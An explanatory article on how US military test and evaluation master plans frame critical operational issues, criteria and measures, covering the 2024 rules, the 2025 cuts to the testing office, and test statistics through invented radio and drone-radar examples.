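# Critical operational issues and criteria in test and evaluation master plans

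## Operational testing and the test and evaluation master plan

A critical operational issue is a question that the US military must answer, by testing a new system under realistic conditions, before it can judge whether the system is fit for use. A typical issue is whether a unit equipped with the system can carry out its mission. Testers attach criteria, or standards for the answer, to each issue and record measures, such as the share of shots that hit or the hours between breakdowns, to see whether the system meets them. The issues, criteria and measures traditionally appear in the test and evaluation master plan ("the plan"), the agreed document that sets out what a defense program will test, why, when and with what resources.

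Critical operational issues were developed around vehicles, radars and missiles, and they mostly concern how well a system does its job. Whether they could also cover conduct, such as whether a tool reports its own uncertainty honestly, depends on the criteria an issue must meet and on how far the Pentagon's rules still require such issues. The rules changed in December 2024, and the office that oversees them shrank sharply in 2025.

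### Developmental and operational tests

Developmental testing checks a system against its technical requirements, such as whether a radio transmits at the required power or an engine starts in a cold chamber. Contractors and government engineers do this testing while the design can still change, often in a laboratory or on an instrumented range.

Department of Defense Instruction 5000.98, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), defines an operational test as realistic testing of a system that matches what the force will field, under combat conditions and with typical military users. Those conditions include the terrain and weather the unit expects and the jamming, cyberattacks and weapons it will face. Under the instruction, the manufacturer's employees may take part only as far as they would help to run or maintain the system in real operations, so a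 company engineer who would not support the system in wartime cannot fix problems for the operator during the test.

The results feed a judgment on several qualities, which the same instruction defines in its glossary:

- Operational effectiveness is how well "the unit equipped with the system" can carry out and support its missions in environments that an enemy contests, that other traffic crowds and that regulations restrict.
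- Operational suitability is the degree to which a force can put the system into field use and keep it there satisfactorily. The definition names fifteen considerations, among them reliability, maintainability, safety, the human interface, manpower and training.
- Survivability is the degree to which the system and its users can come through an attack and resume the mission. It covers how easily an enemy can engage the system, what a hit does to it, how fast it recovers and how many people get hurt.

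Evaluations of weapons also cover lethality, the effect on the target. Most of the evidence on survivability and lethality comes from live fire testing, in which testers attack a combat-ready system with real or substitute threats, or fire the weapon at realistic targets.

The subject of the first definition is the unit. A radio can pass every bench test and still leave a company out of contact because its batteries are too heavy to carry or its menus are too slow to use under fire. Developmental testing might never reveal these problems, since no technical requirement covers them.

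Operational testing also comes in stages. An early operational assessment can rely largely on design documents and early data. Later operational assessments use prototypes or pre-production systems. Initial operational test and evaluation, the main stage, is a dedicated field test held before full-rate production or full deployment. Follow-on tests cover later modifications, new threats and repairs of old faults. Programs on the middle tier of acquisition, a fast track for prototypes and rapid fielding, hold an operational demonstration instead.

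### The legal basis

Two sections of Title 10 of the United States Code provide most of the legal basis for operational testing. Section 139 establishes the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation ("the test director"), who advises the Secretary of Defense on operational and live fire testing and reports on it independently. Congress created the office in 1983. In a letter to the Secretary published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026), two members of Congress trace the office's origin to scandals over weapons such as the M16 rifle, which malfunctioned in Vietnam.

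Section 4171, which older documents cite as section 2399, requires the initial operational test. Under the Department of Defense instruction, a major defense acquisition program may not go beyond low-rate initial production until the test director has sent a report on that test to the Secretary and the congressional defense committees. The instruction's wording does not require the report to be favorable, so a program can in principle go ahead with a poor result as long as Congress has received it.

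Each military department runs its own operational tests through an agency that answers to the service chief and is independent of the office developing the system. The Navy's agency is the Operational Test and Evaluation Force in Norfolk. It evaluates naval aircraft, ships, submarines and space systems for the Navy and the Marine Corps, according to *Operational Test and Evaluation Force hold Change of Office Ceremony*, a June 2026 notice from DVIDS, the military's media service.

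### A critical operational issue in one example

Suppose the Army is buying a new radio for infantry companies. (The radio and its figures are invented.) A technical requirement might be that the radio transmit at five watts. A critical operational issue would be whether an infantry company equipped with the radio can keep contact with its platoons throughout a three-day mission.

An engineer with a power meter can check whether a radio transmits at five watts. Testing whether a company can use it to keep contact with its platoons takes a company, three days, hilly terrain and people playing the enemy. It also takes a criterion, because "keep contact" is too loose to judge. The criterion might be that at least 90 percent of messages must arrive within ten seconds. The measure is the share of messages that arrive in time, and 90 percent is the threshold, the minimum acceptable value. The issue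 is critical because a "no" would put the whole purchase in doubt, even if the radio transmits at five watts.

Reliability and training would raise other issues, which concern suitability. The services have their own formats for writing these issues, and the Army refers to the issues and their criteria together as "critical operational issues and criteria."

### Who writes the plan and who approves it

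The Department of Defense's *Test and Evaluation Master Plans and Test and Evaluation Strategies* (2024), Manual 5000.100, sets the rules for the plan. It took effect on December 9, 2024, the same day as the instruction, and cancelled the January 2017 guidebook that program offices had used until then.

The program manager, who is responsible for the system's cost, schedule and performance, starts the process by chartering a working group, also known as the integrated test team. Under the instruction, the group includes the operational test agency, developmental testers, users, intelligence staff, safety officers, human factors specialists and, where the test director oversees the program, someone from that office. The group drafts the plan alongside the acquisition strategy, early enough to influence the requirements and the contract. An early version goes into the request for proposals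 so that bidders know what tests to expect and what data they must hand over.

Two assessments determine the amount of testing. The first establishes how much independent testing the program needs and how much it can rely on earlier tests, based on factors such as the system's complexity and the quality of the earlier work. The second starts from the mission and examines the threats to it to identify the weaknesses that most need testing.

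Who approves the plan depends on whether the program is on the test director's public oversight list, which covers programs that are large, attract high interest from Congress or the department, or provide a critical capability. The manager of a listed program must submit the final plan to the test director at least 30 days before the decision it supports, unless the parties agree on another schedule. Plans for other programs go to the milestone decision authority, the official who decides whether a program enters its next phase. In both cases, operational and live fire tests cannot begin until the plan is approved, and the approval also covers the projected funding. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering separately approves the developmental part of the plan for some of the largest programs.

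The master plan doesn't replace the detailed test plan that the test agency writes for each event. On listed programs, the test director also approves each detailed plan. Once testing starts, changes require the director's agreement. If the testers fail to collect or lose required data, the test counts as incomplete unless the director waives the requirement.

### The integrated decision support key

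The Department of Defense manual divides the plan into three parts. The first describes the mission, the system and the people responsible, the second describes the test program, and the third describes the resources and budget. The second part begins with the integrated decision support key, usually a table, which links each program decision to the evidence needed to make it.

The team building a test and evaluation master plan first lists the decisions ahead: interim ones such as the start of low-rate production, then fielding or full-rate production, then updates after fielding. For each decision, it asks what the decision-maker needs to know. Defense Acquisition University's *Test and Evaluation Master Plan (TEMP)*, a page on the Pentagon's training site, quotes an earlier instruction on this step, under which the manager works out what people already know about the capability, what they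 still need to know, and when they need to know it.

The answers become measures and evaluation criteria, set at a level that suits the system's maturity, so a prototype radio does not have to meet the standard for a finished one. The team then assigns events to the measures. Contractor tests, developmental tests, operational tests, live fire tests and validated simulations can supply data, and one event can serve several purposes. For each event, the plan must give the scope, conditions and sample size, with statistical power and confidence where these apply. The team updates the key after every event, and the initial operational test addresses any questions that earlier tests left unanswered.

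For the invented radio, part of a key might look like this:

| Decision | Measure and criterion | Events that supply the data |
|---|---|---|
| Start low-rate production | Messages arriving within ten seconds between moving vehicles: at least 80 percent | Contractor laboratory test; developmental range test; operational assessment with one platoon |
| Start full-rate production | Messages arriving within ten seconds during company missions under jamming: at least 90 percent | Initial operational test with an infantry company |
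| Start full-rate production | Hours of use between failures that stop a mission: at least 300 | Developmental reliability test, if its data qualify; initial operational test |
| Release a software update | Messages arriving within ten seconds: no worse than before the update | Automated regression test; follow-on operational test |

The key is useful because it exposes waste and gaps. A test that supports no decision has no row in the table, and an empty third column shows that a decision is about to be made without supporting evidence. However, the table doesn't require a statement of the question being tested. Two of its rows bear on whether the company can keep contact during a mission, but a reader would have to infer that question from the numbers.

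### Where the critical operational issue stands in the rules

The term "critical operational issues" has nearly disappeared from the department-wide documents. Instruction 5000.98 doesn't use it, even in its long glossary. The closest thing is a passing reference, in the part on software, to mapping test data to "critical assessment areas." The Department of Defense manual uses the term once, in a table for urgent acquisitions, the pathway for needs that the department wants to meet in less than two years. The table's entry on the decision support key calls for testing "rigorous enough to rapidly evaluate critical operational issues." The manual doesn't define the phrase and has no corresponding line for major programs, where issues traditionally mattered most. The line seems more like a remnant of older guidance than a rule meant only for urgent purchases.

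Older guidance explicitly included critical operational issues in the plan. The Defense Acquisition University page, still online in June 2026, says that the plan relates a program's schedule and resources to its key performance parameters, critical technical parameters and critical operational issues, and that a service may put the criteria for its issues in an annex. The page also quotes the 2020 test instruction, under which the operational test agency drew up an evaluation framework connecting operational issues, decision points and data. Testers could therefore use the decision support key to see which decision needed evidence and the framework to see which question that evidence answered. The 2024 instruction superseded the earlier one on operational and live fire testing. The training page had not been updated and still referred readers to the guidebook that the manual had cancelled.

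The substance has changed less than the word count suggests. Effectiveness is defined by whether the unit can do its missions, so the definition serves as a standing issue for every program. The manual also still requires measures and criteria, and it doesn't forbid programs to write issues and tie the measures to them. But programs have lost a department-wide prompt to state the particular question before choosing the numbers. The loss may be small for a radio, since anyone can guess why message delivery matters, but an unfamiliar concern is more likely to be missed. Nobody is likely to propose a measure of honest uncertainty reporting unless someone has first asked whether the operator can rely on what the system reports about itself. Such a question could fit under suitability, where the manual lists usability and user trust. The manual refers AI-enabled systems to a manual of their own.

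### The changes of 2025 and 2026

Less than six months after the rules were issued, the office responsible for them lost most of its civilian posts. In a memorandum issued on May 27, 2025, under the title *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office reduced to 30 civilians and 15 military personnel, with no more than one senior executive. He also ordered contractor support to end within seven days and appointed Carroll Quade, then the Navy's deputy for test and evaluation, to perform the director's duties. Hegseth wrote that an internal review had found redundant and non-statutory functions, and he promised savings of more than $300 million a year.

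Accounts of the cut's size differ because they use different baselines. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) counted 94 people on staff, which makes the reduction a little over half. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit arm of Congress, counted 126 authorized civilian positions, which makes it about three quarters. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight, watchdog finds* (2026) reports a partial recovery to 45 positions by September 2025. But the memorandum's 30 civilians and 15 service members also total 45, so the figure may not show a recovery.

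GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (June 30, 2026) found that the changes had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity to oversee tests. Staff told the auditors that they had taken on more programs, or programs in unfamiliar fields, and that this raised the risk of systems reaching troops with undocumented shortfalls. A work stoppage on a support contract also disrupted access to test data for about two months, which matters because the planning method depends on reusing data from one event to the next. These findings are mostly the judgments of staff whose colleagues had lost their jobs, and Military Times points out that GAO reported a risk but no confirmed case of a faulty system reaching the field.

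The shorter oversight list has a more direct effect on the plan. The list shrank from 265 programs in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, after several years between 237 and 266. Some programs left because they had finished testing, merged or ended, so not all of the drop represents lost scrutiny. But under the manual's rule, any continuing program that leaves the list takes its plan to the milestone decision authority for approval, and the test director no longer has to approve the questions, the measures or the amount of testing. In February 2026 the list included only 15 of roughly 110 middle-tier efforts. Staff worried that the services might choose that track to avoid testing requirements, and GAO asked whether explicit rules should bring such programs under the office's oversight.

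Congress had already required the Secretary, in Section 904 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, to request enough funding for the testing office to do its statutory work, according to the letter from the Office of Senator Warren. The letter argues that the department is not meeting that obligation. It also complains that all of the testing office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by July 31, 2026. Terrill (2026) also reported the removal in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*. Those reports were the easiest way for outsiders to see how tests had turned out. Section 139 requires an unclassified version of any annual report that the director classifies or restricts.

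In August 2025 the department also moved to end the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System, the process through which the Joint Staff had reviewed and validated what the services wanted to buy. In November Hegseth announced that "portfolio acquisition executives" would replace program executive officers within what he renamed the Warfighting Acquisition System. "Speed to delivery is now our organizing principle," he said. Ending the Joint Staff process affects the test and evaluation master plan because the plan's thresholds usually come from requirements documents. Under the manual, the plan's inputs include documents from that process, and major programs are to include its requirements. The manual also allows other requirements documents, so the plan can still draw thresholds from those, but the origin of a criterion now depends more on the service that wants the system.

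There is only indirect evidence on whether the December 2024 instruction and manual remain in force. In December 2025 GAO made 13 recommendations for updating test policy, in part because the rules for major and middle-tier programs largely failed to bring testers in early. According to the letter from the Office of Senator Warren, the department and the services had addressed none of them by August 12, 2026. A thorough rewrite before that date is therefore unlikely, but a smaller amendment or a cancellation is possible. The two documents are best read as the latest known rules, though their status in October 2026 is unconfirmed. They were written for a larger test office and a requirements process that the department has since set out to replace.

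## How a critical operational issue and its criteria are written

The Pentagon's department-wide rules of December 2024 don't explain how to write a critical operational issue. Instructions come from the services and from older Pentagon guidance, all issued between 2006 and August 2024. These documents largely agree on how to word the issue as a question, but they differ on whether the question should include the threshold for passing.

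### Wording the question

AcqNotes, a reference website on defense acquisition, defines critical operational issues as the matters of effectiveness and suitability that testers must examine to judge whether a system can perform its mission. The definition excludes "parameters, objectives, or thresholds." A parameter is a property of the equipment, such as a radio's transmitting power, and an objective is a value beyond the threshold that the buyer hopes to reach. All three belong in the plan, but at a lower level than the issue.

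The question contains no numbers because a system can meet a numerical threshold and still fail the mission. Suppose the issue for the hypothetical infantry radio were whether it delivers 90 percent of messages within ten seconds. The answer could be yes even if the late messages included every call for medical evacuation. If the issue is instead whether the company can keep contact with its platoons, the evaluator has a reason to check which messages arrived late.

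According to AcqNotes, an issue is normally a question that "must be answered in the affirmative" for a proper evaluation of effectiveness. This is best read as advice to word every issue so that "yes" is the good answer, since a test that ends in a "no" has also evaluated the system. Consistent wording spares readers from working out which answer is the good one for each question in a list of results.

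The site gives four sample issues: whether the system will "detect the threat in a combat environment at the adequate range" for the mission to succeed, whether it will "be safe to operate in a combat environment", whether it can accomplish its critical missions, and whether it is ready for operations with other services and with allies. These are templates, and a real program would name the threat, the unit and the mission. The safety question doesn't describe a mission task, so the form already allows questions about how a system affects its users.

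In a guidebook since replaced by the 2024 manual, the test director's office (DOT&E, 2017) advised that critical issues should "represent a significant risk if not satisfactorily resolved." This covers questions that a test leaves unanswered as well as those with a bad answer. If the jammers break down and the company finishes its mission without interference, testers still don't know whether the radio works under jamming, so the risk remains.

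By that standard, batteries that die on the first night merit an issue because they would stop the purchase, but a carrying case that wears out quickly does not.

DOT&E also wanted few issues but did not specify a number. Under TRADOC's *Concept Development, Capabilities Determination, and Capabilities Integration* (2013), a regulation of the Army's Training and Doctrine Command, the issues should reduce many operational considerations to a handful that matter to the mission. With twenty issues, testers would have fewer troops and less range time for each, and program officials would find it easier to dismiss a failure on any one of them. DOT&E pointed drafters to the requirements documents, doctrine, threat assessments, concepts of operations, and earlier studies comparing ways of meeting the need to help them choose the issues.

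### The Army's four parts

The Army attaches the standard directly to the question. Under the U.S. Army's *Test and Evaluation Policy* (2006), known as Army Regulation 73-1, each issue comes with a scope, criteria and a rationale. The invented radio might have an entry like this:

- Issue: Can an infantry company equipped with the radio keep contact with its platoons throughout a three-day mission?
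- Scope: The company moves on foot and in vehicles through hills and a small town, by day and by night. Its usual operators have taken the standard course, and they carry only their normal load of batteries. An opposing force jams the radios as the threat assessment predicts.
- Criterion: At least 90 percent of messages arrive within ten seconds.
- Rationale: The requirements document sets the 90 percent figure. Operators who hear no reply after about ten seconds tend to repeat the message, and the repeats crowd the channel.

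The scope affects the difficulty of the test as much as the criterion does. A radio that delivers 95 percent of messages on a quiet training range might deliver 70 percent under jamming. Removing the jammers from the scope would lower the standard a great deal without changing the criterion.

The rationale is useful when someone wants to change the number. TRADOC's regulation allowed officials to ask for a lower threshold where the cost of fully meeting a requirement far exceeded its operational benefit, and it gave the first reviewers 21 days to handle a request. If the radio's maker can reach only 85 percent at a reasonable price, a reviewer needs to know why the threshold was set at 90. It is easier to relax if it was based on the old radio's performance than if it marks the point where the channel clogs.

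The U.S. Army wanted the criteria to describe a system that is "just good enough" in trained readiness, deployability, sustainability and critical mission performance. A criterion should therefore mark the level below which the Army would not want the system, even if the engineers expect to do better. The regulation also barred drafters from sorting the issues into categories such as suitability and survivability, on the grounds that a good issue spans several of them. The radio issue does, since a flat battery, a jammer or a badly trained operator could each cause the company to lose contact.

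The regulation also requires the criteria to include every key performance parameter, meaning a characteristic that the requirements document treats as essential to the capability. But some of these parameters are only distantly related to the mission. A weight limit of five kilograms, for example, might become a criterion alongside message delivery even if the company could manage with six. TRADOC limited the problem by telling drafters of requirements to add no more than three key performance parameters to the mandatory ones. A general officer or senior civilian had to certify in writing that each added threshold was "absolutely critical."

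### Who drafts the Army's issues and who approves them

In the Army, the issues and criteria are drafted by the proponent, the school or center that represents the users of a type of equipment. For an infantry radio, those users would be the soldiers who carry it and the commanders who depend on it. The proponent contributes the issues and criteria to the plan, which the program manager owns. The working group on testing, which includes the independent evaluator, helps settle the final text.

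Under TRADOC's 2013 regulation, a director at the Army Capabilities Integration Center validated the issues for larger programs and for any program under Pentagon or joint oversight. For smaller programs, the proponent's representative on the working group validated them. This is a weaker check because the proponent also wrote the issues.

In the structure described in Defense Acquisition University's *Test & Evaluation Management Guide*, the plan then goes to the Army Test and Evaluation Executive, the only official who can approve it for Army headquarters. The Army Evaluation Center, an independent part of the Army's test command, later judges most systems against the approved criteria. This separation keeps the program manager from writing the issues and the evaluator from setting the criteria. Some interest in the outcome remains, since the proponent usually asked for the system and may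 want to see it fielded.

The first set of issues and criteria must be ready for Milestone B, the decision that starts full development. The proponent updates them for Milestone C, the decision on low-rate production. Each later increment of the system gets its own set. The criteria in every set describe the maturity the Army expects at the full-rate production decision.

### What a missed criterion means for production

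Under the 2006 regulation, a breach of a criterion is a reason to delay full-rate production "unless other evidence of acceptable system operational effectiveness and suitability is provided." TRADOC repeated the rule in 2013. A breach therefore creates a presumption against going ahead. If the radio delivers 86 percent of its messages in time, the program manager can't just argue that 86 is close to the required 90, but could show that the company completed every mission and that the late messages were routine reports.

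The U.S. Army regulation also delays the start of a test when a system has little chance of satisfying its critical operational criteria and nobody can fix the deficiencies in time. If a radio has already failed in the laboratory, for example, sending a company into the hills with it for three days would take up troops' time and range time to confirm a known result.

The details of these rules may have changed, because the U.S. Army edition of 2006 is now inactive and a newer edition dates from June 2018. The Army's test command has also set out a different approach in *ATEC Continuous Evaluation Campaign*. The command criticizes the usual sequence of contractor, developmental and operational tests because it gives developers little feedback before a final report. Its planners now begin by asking senior leaders what decision they face, what they need to know and "Where can they assume risk?"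 That last question is close to the test for a critical issue, since a risk that leaders are willing to accept doesn't need an issue.

### Navy and Marine Corps practice

The Navy's test agency, the Operational Test and Evaluation Force (OPTEVFOR), organizes its analysis by issue and puts most of the detail in the measures. Under its *Operational Test Planning Handbook* (2024), testers write in the data analysis plan how they will resolve each issue and analyze each of its critical measures. In formal acquisition programs, the result for an issue is satisfactory or unsatisfactory.

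This layout fits the AcqNotes definition, in which thresholds are not part of the issue. The thresholds belong to the measures, and the evaluator needs a further rule, or a judgment, to combine the results of several measures into one answer to the issue. A Navy team could still give an issue its own standard, but the layout doesn't require one.

The Army's form makes a failure hard to hide, because anyone can compare 86 percent with 90, but it commits the drafters to a number years before the test, when they may know little about what the unit needs. The Navy's layout lets the evaluator weigh a narrow miss on one measure against strong results on the others, though two evaluators could weigh them differently. For an unfamiliar subject, such as how accurately a tool reports its uncertainty, the Navy's layout would be easier to start with, although it would also be easier to evade than the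 Army's.

OPTEVFOR's rules also affect when an issue can be resolved. In technology demonstrations that precede formal acquisition, the agency helps to write issues and measures but doesn't rate the issues satisfactory or unsatisfactory. In early tests of prototypes, the manufacturer's technicians often make the repairs, and OPTEVFOR doesn't use the resulting maintenance data to resolve issues. Anyone drafting an issue about repairs at sea should therefore check which test will be the first in which sailors make the repairs.

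The U.S. Marine Corps' *Integrated Test and Evaluation Handbook* (2010) distinguishes testing, which produces data, from evaluation, which compares the data with expected performance. Under the handbook, the Corps' Capabilities Development Directorate, which represents users, writes the list of mission-essential functions and the definitions of failure for most equipment. The Army has a similar document for its reliability requirements.

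The definition of failure can matter more than the threshold. Suppose a radar runs for 1,200 hours in a test. It shuts down three times, and its display freezes nine times, for less than a minute each time. If only the shutdowns count as failures, the radar averages 400 hours between failures and meets a threshold of 300 hours. If the freezes also count, the average falls to 100 hours and the radar misses the threshold. If the users define failure before the test, nobody can choose a definition afterward to suit the result.

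### From the question to the data

The AcqNotes sample on detecting a threat can show how testers turn a question into things they can record. Suppose the Army is buying a radar that is mounted on a supply truck and warns a convoy of small attack drones. (The system and all figures in this example are invented.) The issue becomes, "Can a convoy equipped with the radar detect small attack drones early enough to stop them?"

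Testers can't observe "early enough" directly, so they break the question into measures at different levels. Measures of effectiveness and suitability address the question most directly. A measure of performance describes a single function that contributes to the mission, such as the radar's detection range. Data elements, at the lowest level, are the raw records from which testers calculate the measures.

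| Level | What testers measure or record | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of effectiveness | Share of attacking drones that the convoy stops at least 300 meters away | At least 80 percent |
| Measure of performance | Distance at which a drone first appears on the display | At least 2,300 meters |
| Measure of performance | Time from first appearance to the crew's warning | At most 25 seconds |
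| Measure of performance | False alarms per hour of driving | At most 1 |
| Measure of suitability | Operating hours between failures that stop detection | At least 300 hours |
| Data elements | Drone's position each second; time of each radar detection; recording of the crew's warnings; time of each shot and hit; weather; repair log | None |

A single attack shows how the levels connect. A drone flies toward the convoy at 40 meters per second and appears on the display at 2,500 meters. The crew calls a warning 18 seconds later, when the drone is 1,780 meters away. The gunner takes another 27 seconds to aim and hit it, and by then it is 700 meters away. The radar has met its threshold for distance, the crew has met its threshold for warning time, and the attack counts as a success for the measure of effectiveness.

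The lower-level measures are mainly for diagnosis. If the convoy stops only 60 percent of the drones, the measure of effectiveness doesn't show whether the radar detected them late, the crew hesitated or the gunner missed. Testers can use the lower-level measures to find the cause, but only if someone planned to record the time of each warning, since it can't be recovered afterward.

OPTEVFOR uses linked spreadsheets to guard against such gaps. One ties each measure to the data it requires, and another does the same for test conditions such as weather. Others list the individual runs and trace the test plan back to the original evaluation design. People in the field use test cards, data sheets and survey forms to see what to collect. A tester on the truck may have only a card with boxes for the time and distance, but each box should be traceable to a measure and, through it, to the issue.

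### Where thresholds come from

Under TRADOC's regulation, drafters take the measures of effectiveness and suitability in a program's first plan from the key performance parameters and other performance attributes in the capability development document, which states the program's requirements. After development, a capability production document refines the values based on what the engineers have learned.

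A requirement reflects what is achievable as well as what the mission needs. TRADOC defined the threshold for a key system attribute, the class of requirement just below a key performance parameter, as the minimum value that is essential for an effective capability and achievable at low risk within the available cost, schedule and technology. Those conditions can conflict. If the convoy needs to see drones at 2,300 meters but affordable radars reach only 1,800, a drafter might settle on 1,800. The radar could then meet its threshold in every run while drones still got through. The mission-level question gives evaluators a chance to notice this.

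Sometimes no document supplies a number, and the drafters have to produce one. They can work backward from the mission. In the convoy example, the crew has 25 seconds to confirm a drone and call the warning, and the gunner needs another 25 to aim and hit it. A drone at 40 meters per second covers 2,000 meters in that time. It must not come closer than 300 meters, so the radar has to show it by 2,300 meters:

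detection distance = speed × time needed + safe distance = 40 × 50 + 300 = 2,300 meters

A calculation like this is useful because it shows the assumptions behind the threshold. If the next threat assessment predicts drones that fly at 60 meters per second, the required distance rises to 3,300 meters and the old threshold is out of date.

The 80 percent in the measure of effectiveness does not come from such a formula. Drafters might instead compare the new system with a baseline. The U.S. Army let evaluators use as the baseline the system being replaced, a similar system or a force without the new system, and it preferred existing data to a new baseline test. If convoys with human lookouts stop half of the drones, the criterion could require a set improvement on that figure. This is practical, but it sets a weak standard where the old way of working was poor. Someone still has to decide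 how much improvement justifies the price, and the rationale should record who decided and why.

A measure of conduct would usually start without a threshold from the requirements document. That document may state the range at which a radar must detect a target, but it is less likely to state how often a tool may be confidently wrong. The drafters would need to work out from the mission how many such errors a unit could tolerate, or compare the tool with the people or equipment that do the job now.

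### The case for mission-focused measures

In its guidebook, DOT&E called for measures closely tied to the mission. The 2017 edition renamed the section "Mission-focused Metrics" to "Quantitative Mission-focused Measures." The change cleared up confusion from the previous edition, which had used "metrics," "measures" and "response variables" for the same thing, and reflected a preference for numbers over qualitative descriptions.

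Measurements give testers more information than pass or fail results. If the radar shows a drone at 2,310 meters in one run and 4,000 meters in another, both runs pass, though the first almost failed. Recording the distances lets testers see how much margin the radar has and whether it shrinks in rain. DOT&E's guidebook also called for programs to provide a table of the conditions that could affect performance, with the range of each, its likely effect, and whether testers would let it vary, hold it constant or change it systematically.

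The table matters because an overall average can hide a weakness. Suppose the radar shows drones at an average range of 3,000 meters in dry weather and 1,700 in heavy rain. If nine in ten test runs take place in dry weather, the overall average is 2,870 meters, which seems adequate, but a convoy driving in the rainy season would still receive most of its warnings too late.

Mission-level measures have drawbacks. They depend on the whole unit, so a poor gunner can make a good radar look bad. They also need realistic exercises, which cost more than bench tests and produce fewer results. Designers may also tune the system to any single measure. For example, engineers could make the radar more sensitive so that it shows drones earlier, but the crew would then face so many false alarms that they stopped responding. Plans therefore need some technical measures as well, and should ideally pair a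 measure with another that would get worse if someone improved the first at the system's expense.

Testers can still use soldiers' opinions despite the preference for numbers. The same edition of the guidebook added a section on designing surveys. A well-designed survey turns judgments about a display or a workload into ratings that testers can compare across crews and conditions.

### Common drafting faults

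Writers are most often tempted to turn a specification into an issue by rephrasing it as a question. For example, an engineer with a test drone can answer "Does the radar show a small drone at 2,300 meters?" A better issue is "Can a convoy equipped with the radar detect small attack drones early enough to stop them?" The detection distance then belongs in the measures under that issue.

Drafters also join two questions with "and." The issue "Can the convoy detect drones and repair the radar on the road?" has no clear answer if the crew detects every drone but can't fix a broken antenna. The drafters could write two issues, or they could follow the Army's approach and ask whether the convoy can protect itself from drones throughout a five-day supply run, with separate criteria for detection and repair.

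Words such as "improve" and "enhance" make an issue too easy to pass. The answer to "Does the radar improve the convoy's protection?" is yes even if the convoy stops only one more drone in a hundred, and the question has no baseline for comparison. A better wording is "Is a convoy with the radar better protected against drones than the same convoy with lookouts alone?" The criterion is then the smallest improvement that would justify buying the radar.

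Some issues are worded so that "yes" is the unfavorable answer. If the question is "Does the warning tone distract the driver?", a reader who scans a list of answers may count a yes as a success. "Can the driver control the truck safely while the radar sounds warnings?" covers the same concern, with yes as the favorable answer.

Wording an issue to cover every condition also causes problems. No test could answer "Is the radar effective in all operating conditions?", because some conditions will always be untested. The writer can fix this by asking about the convoy's mission and listing the conditions in the scope: open and built-up country, day and night, dry weather and heavy rain, single drones and groups of up to four.

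A frequent fault in criteria is the use of averages. A radar that shows half of the drones at 4,000 meters and the other half at 600 meters exactly meets the criterion "The average detection distance is at least 2,300 meters," but half of its warnings would come far too late. The criterion should instead specify the share of drones that the radar must show in time: "The radar shows at least 90 percent of approaching drones before they come within 2,300 meters."

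Drafters who can't agree on a number sometimes write "Threshold: to be determined." Under the U.S. Army regulation, working groups were to keep that phrase to a minimum in their plans. A number set after the test may be based more on the results than on the mission. A provisional entry is better, such as "80 percent, from the study of alternatives; the proponent will confirm or replace this figure before Milestone C." Testers can plan around it, and it identifies who must defend or change the figure.

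## How test results settle an issue

A test only samples what a system will do in the field. If a convoy stops 26 of 32 attacking drones, it has met a criterion of stopping 80 percent, but it might do worse in the next 32 attacks. Testers use statistics to plan for this uncertainty and to state how much of it remains. Evaluators then have to use judgment to combine several results into one answer for each issue, and Pentagon officials disagree about how much judgment to allow.

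### Choosing the test conditions

A factor is a condition that may change the result, such as the weather. Its levels are the settings that testers try, such as dry weather and heavy rain. The scope for the invented convoy radar includes four factors: open or built-up country, day or night, dry weather or heavy rain, and one drone or four. Two levels of each factor give 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 combinations, and two attacks in each combination make 32 runs.

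Statisticians call this approach design of experiments. It needs fewer runs because each one serves several comparisons. Testers can compare the 16 dry runs with the 16 wet ones, then split the same 32 runs into day and night. They can also see whether rain shortens the detection distance only after dark. If they had flown every wet attack at night, they couldn't separate the effect of rain from the effect of darkness.

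J. Michael Gilmore, who became test director in 2009, made this approach central to his reviews of test plans. In DOT&E's *FY 2013 Annual Report* (2014), he rejected uncontrolled "free play" as a test method, though he wanted operators and the opposing force to react as they would in combat. The testers would choose the weather, the hour and the number of drones, and the crew would decide how to respond. Gilmore also warned that dropping test conditions to save money is "a false economy", because troops will meet those conditions anyway.

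### Confidence and power

Any test can pass a bad system or fail a good one. In a British defense reliability manual hosted by the Safety and Reliability Society, passing a bad system is the customer's risk and failing a good one is the supplier's risk.

Confidence limits the risk of a wrong pass. If a test must demonstrate a threshold at 95 percent confidence, a system that falls just short of the threshold has at most a 5 percent chance of passing. Power is the chance that a test will detect a real difference, such as a loss of range in the rain or a comfortable margin above the threshold. A test with low power often fails good systems and misses real weaknesses.

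Suppose heavy rain shortens the radar's detection distance by 600 meters, and the distance also varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 600 meters. With 16 dry and 16 wet runs, testers have about a 78 percent chance of detecting the difference at 95 percent confidence. With four of each, the chance falls to about 22 percent, so testers would learn almost nothing about rain from a finding of "no significant effect."

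DOT&E estimated that measures on a continuous scale, such as distance or time, need at most half as many test runs as pass-or-fail measures for a similar goal. According to DOT&E's annual report for fiscal 2016, the Navy had written several draft requirements for the SPY-6, a new destroyer radar, as probabilities, and verifying one key performance parameter would have taken hundreds of stand-ins for ballistic and cruise missiles. The testers suggested measures based on time and range, and the Navy adopted similar ones.

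### Demonstrating a low failure rate

Some concerns are pass or fail by nature. Suppose the invented infantry radio has an emergency button, and the criterion is that it fails in less than 1 percent of presses. If the true failure rate were exactly 1 percent, the chance of n presses in a row without a failure would be 0.99ⁿ. For 95 percent confidence, that chance must be no more than 5 percent:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05

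n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) = 298.07

To rule out a failure rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence, the testers need 299 presses without a failure. A plan that allows one failure needs 473 presses. For a test that allows no failures, the number of trials needed is n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p), rounded up, where C is the confidence and p is the failure rate to rule out.

The plan protects the Army well, but it is hard on the manufacturer. A longer test that tolerates a few failures gives a good button a fairer chance:

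| True failure rate | Chance of passing: 299 presses, no failures allowed | Chance of passing: 913 presses, up to four failures allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 74 percent | Over 99 percent |
| 0.5 percent | 22 percent | 52 percent |
| 1 percent | 5 percent | 5 percent |
| 2 percent | 0.2 percent | Under 0.1 percent |

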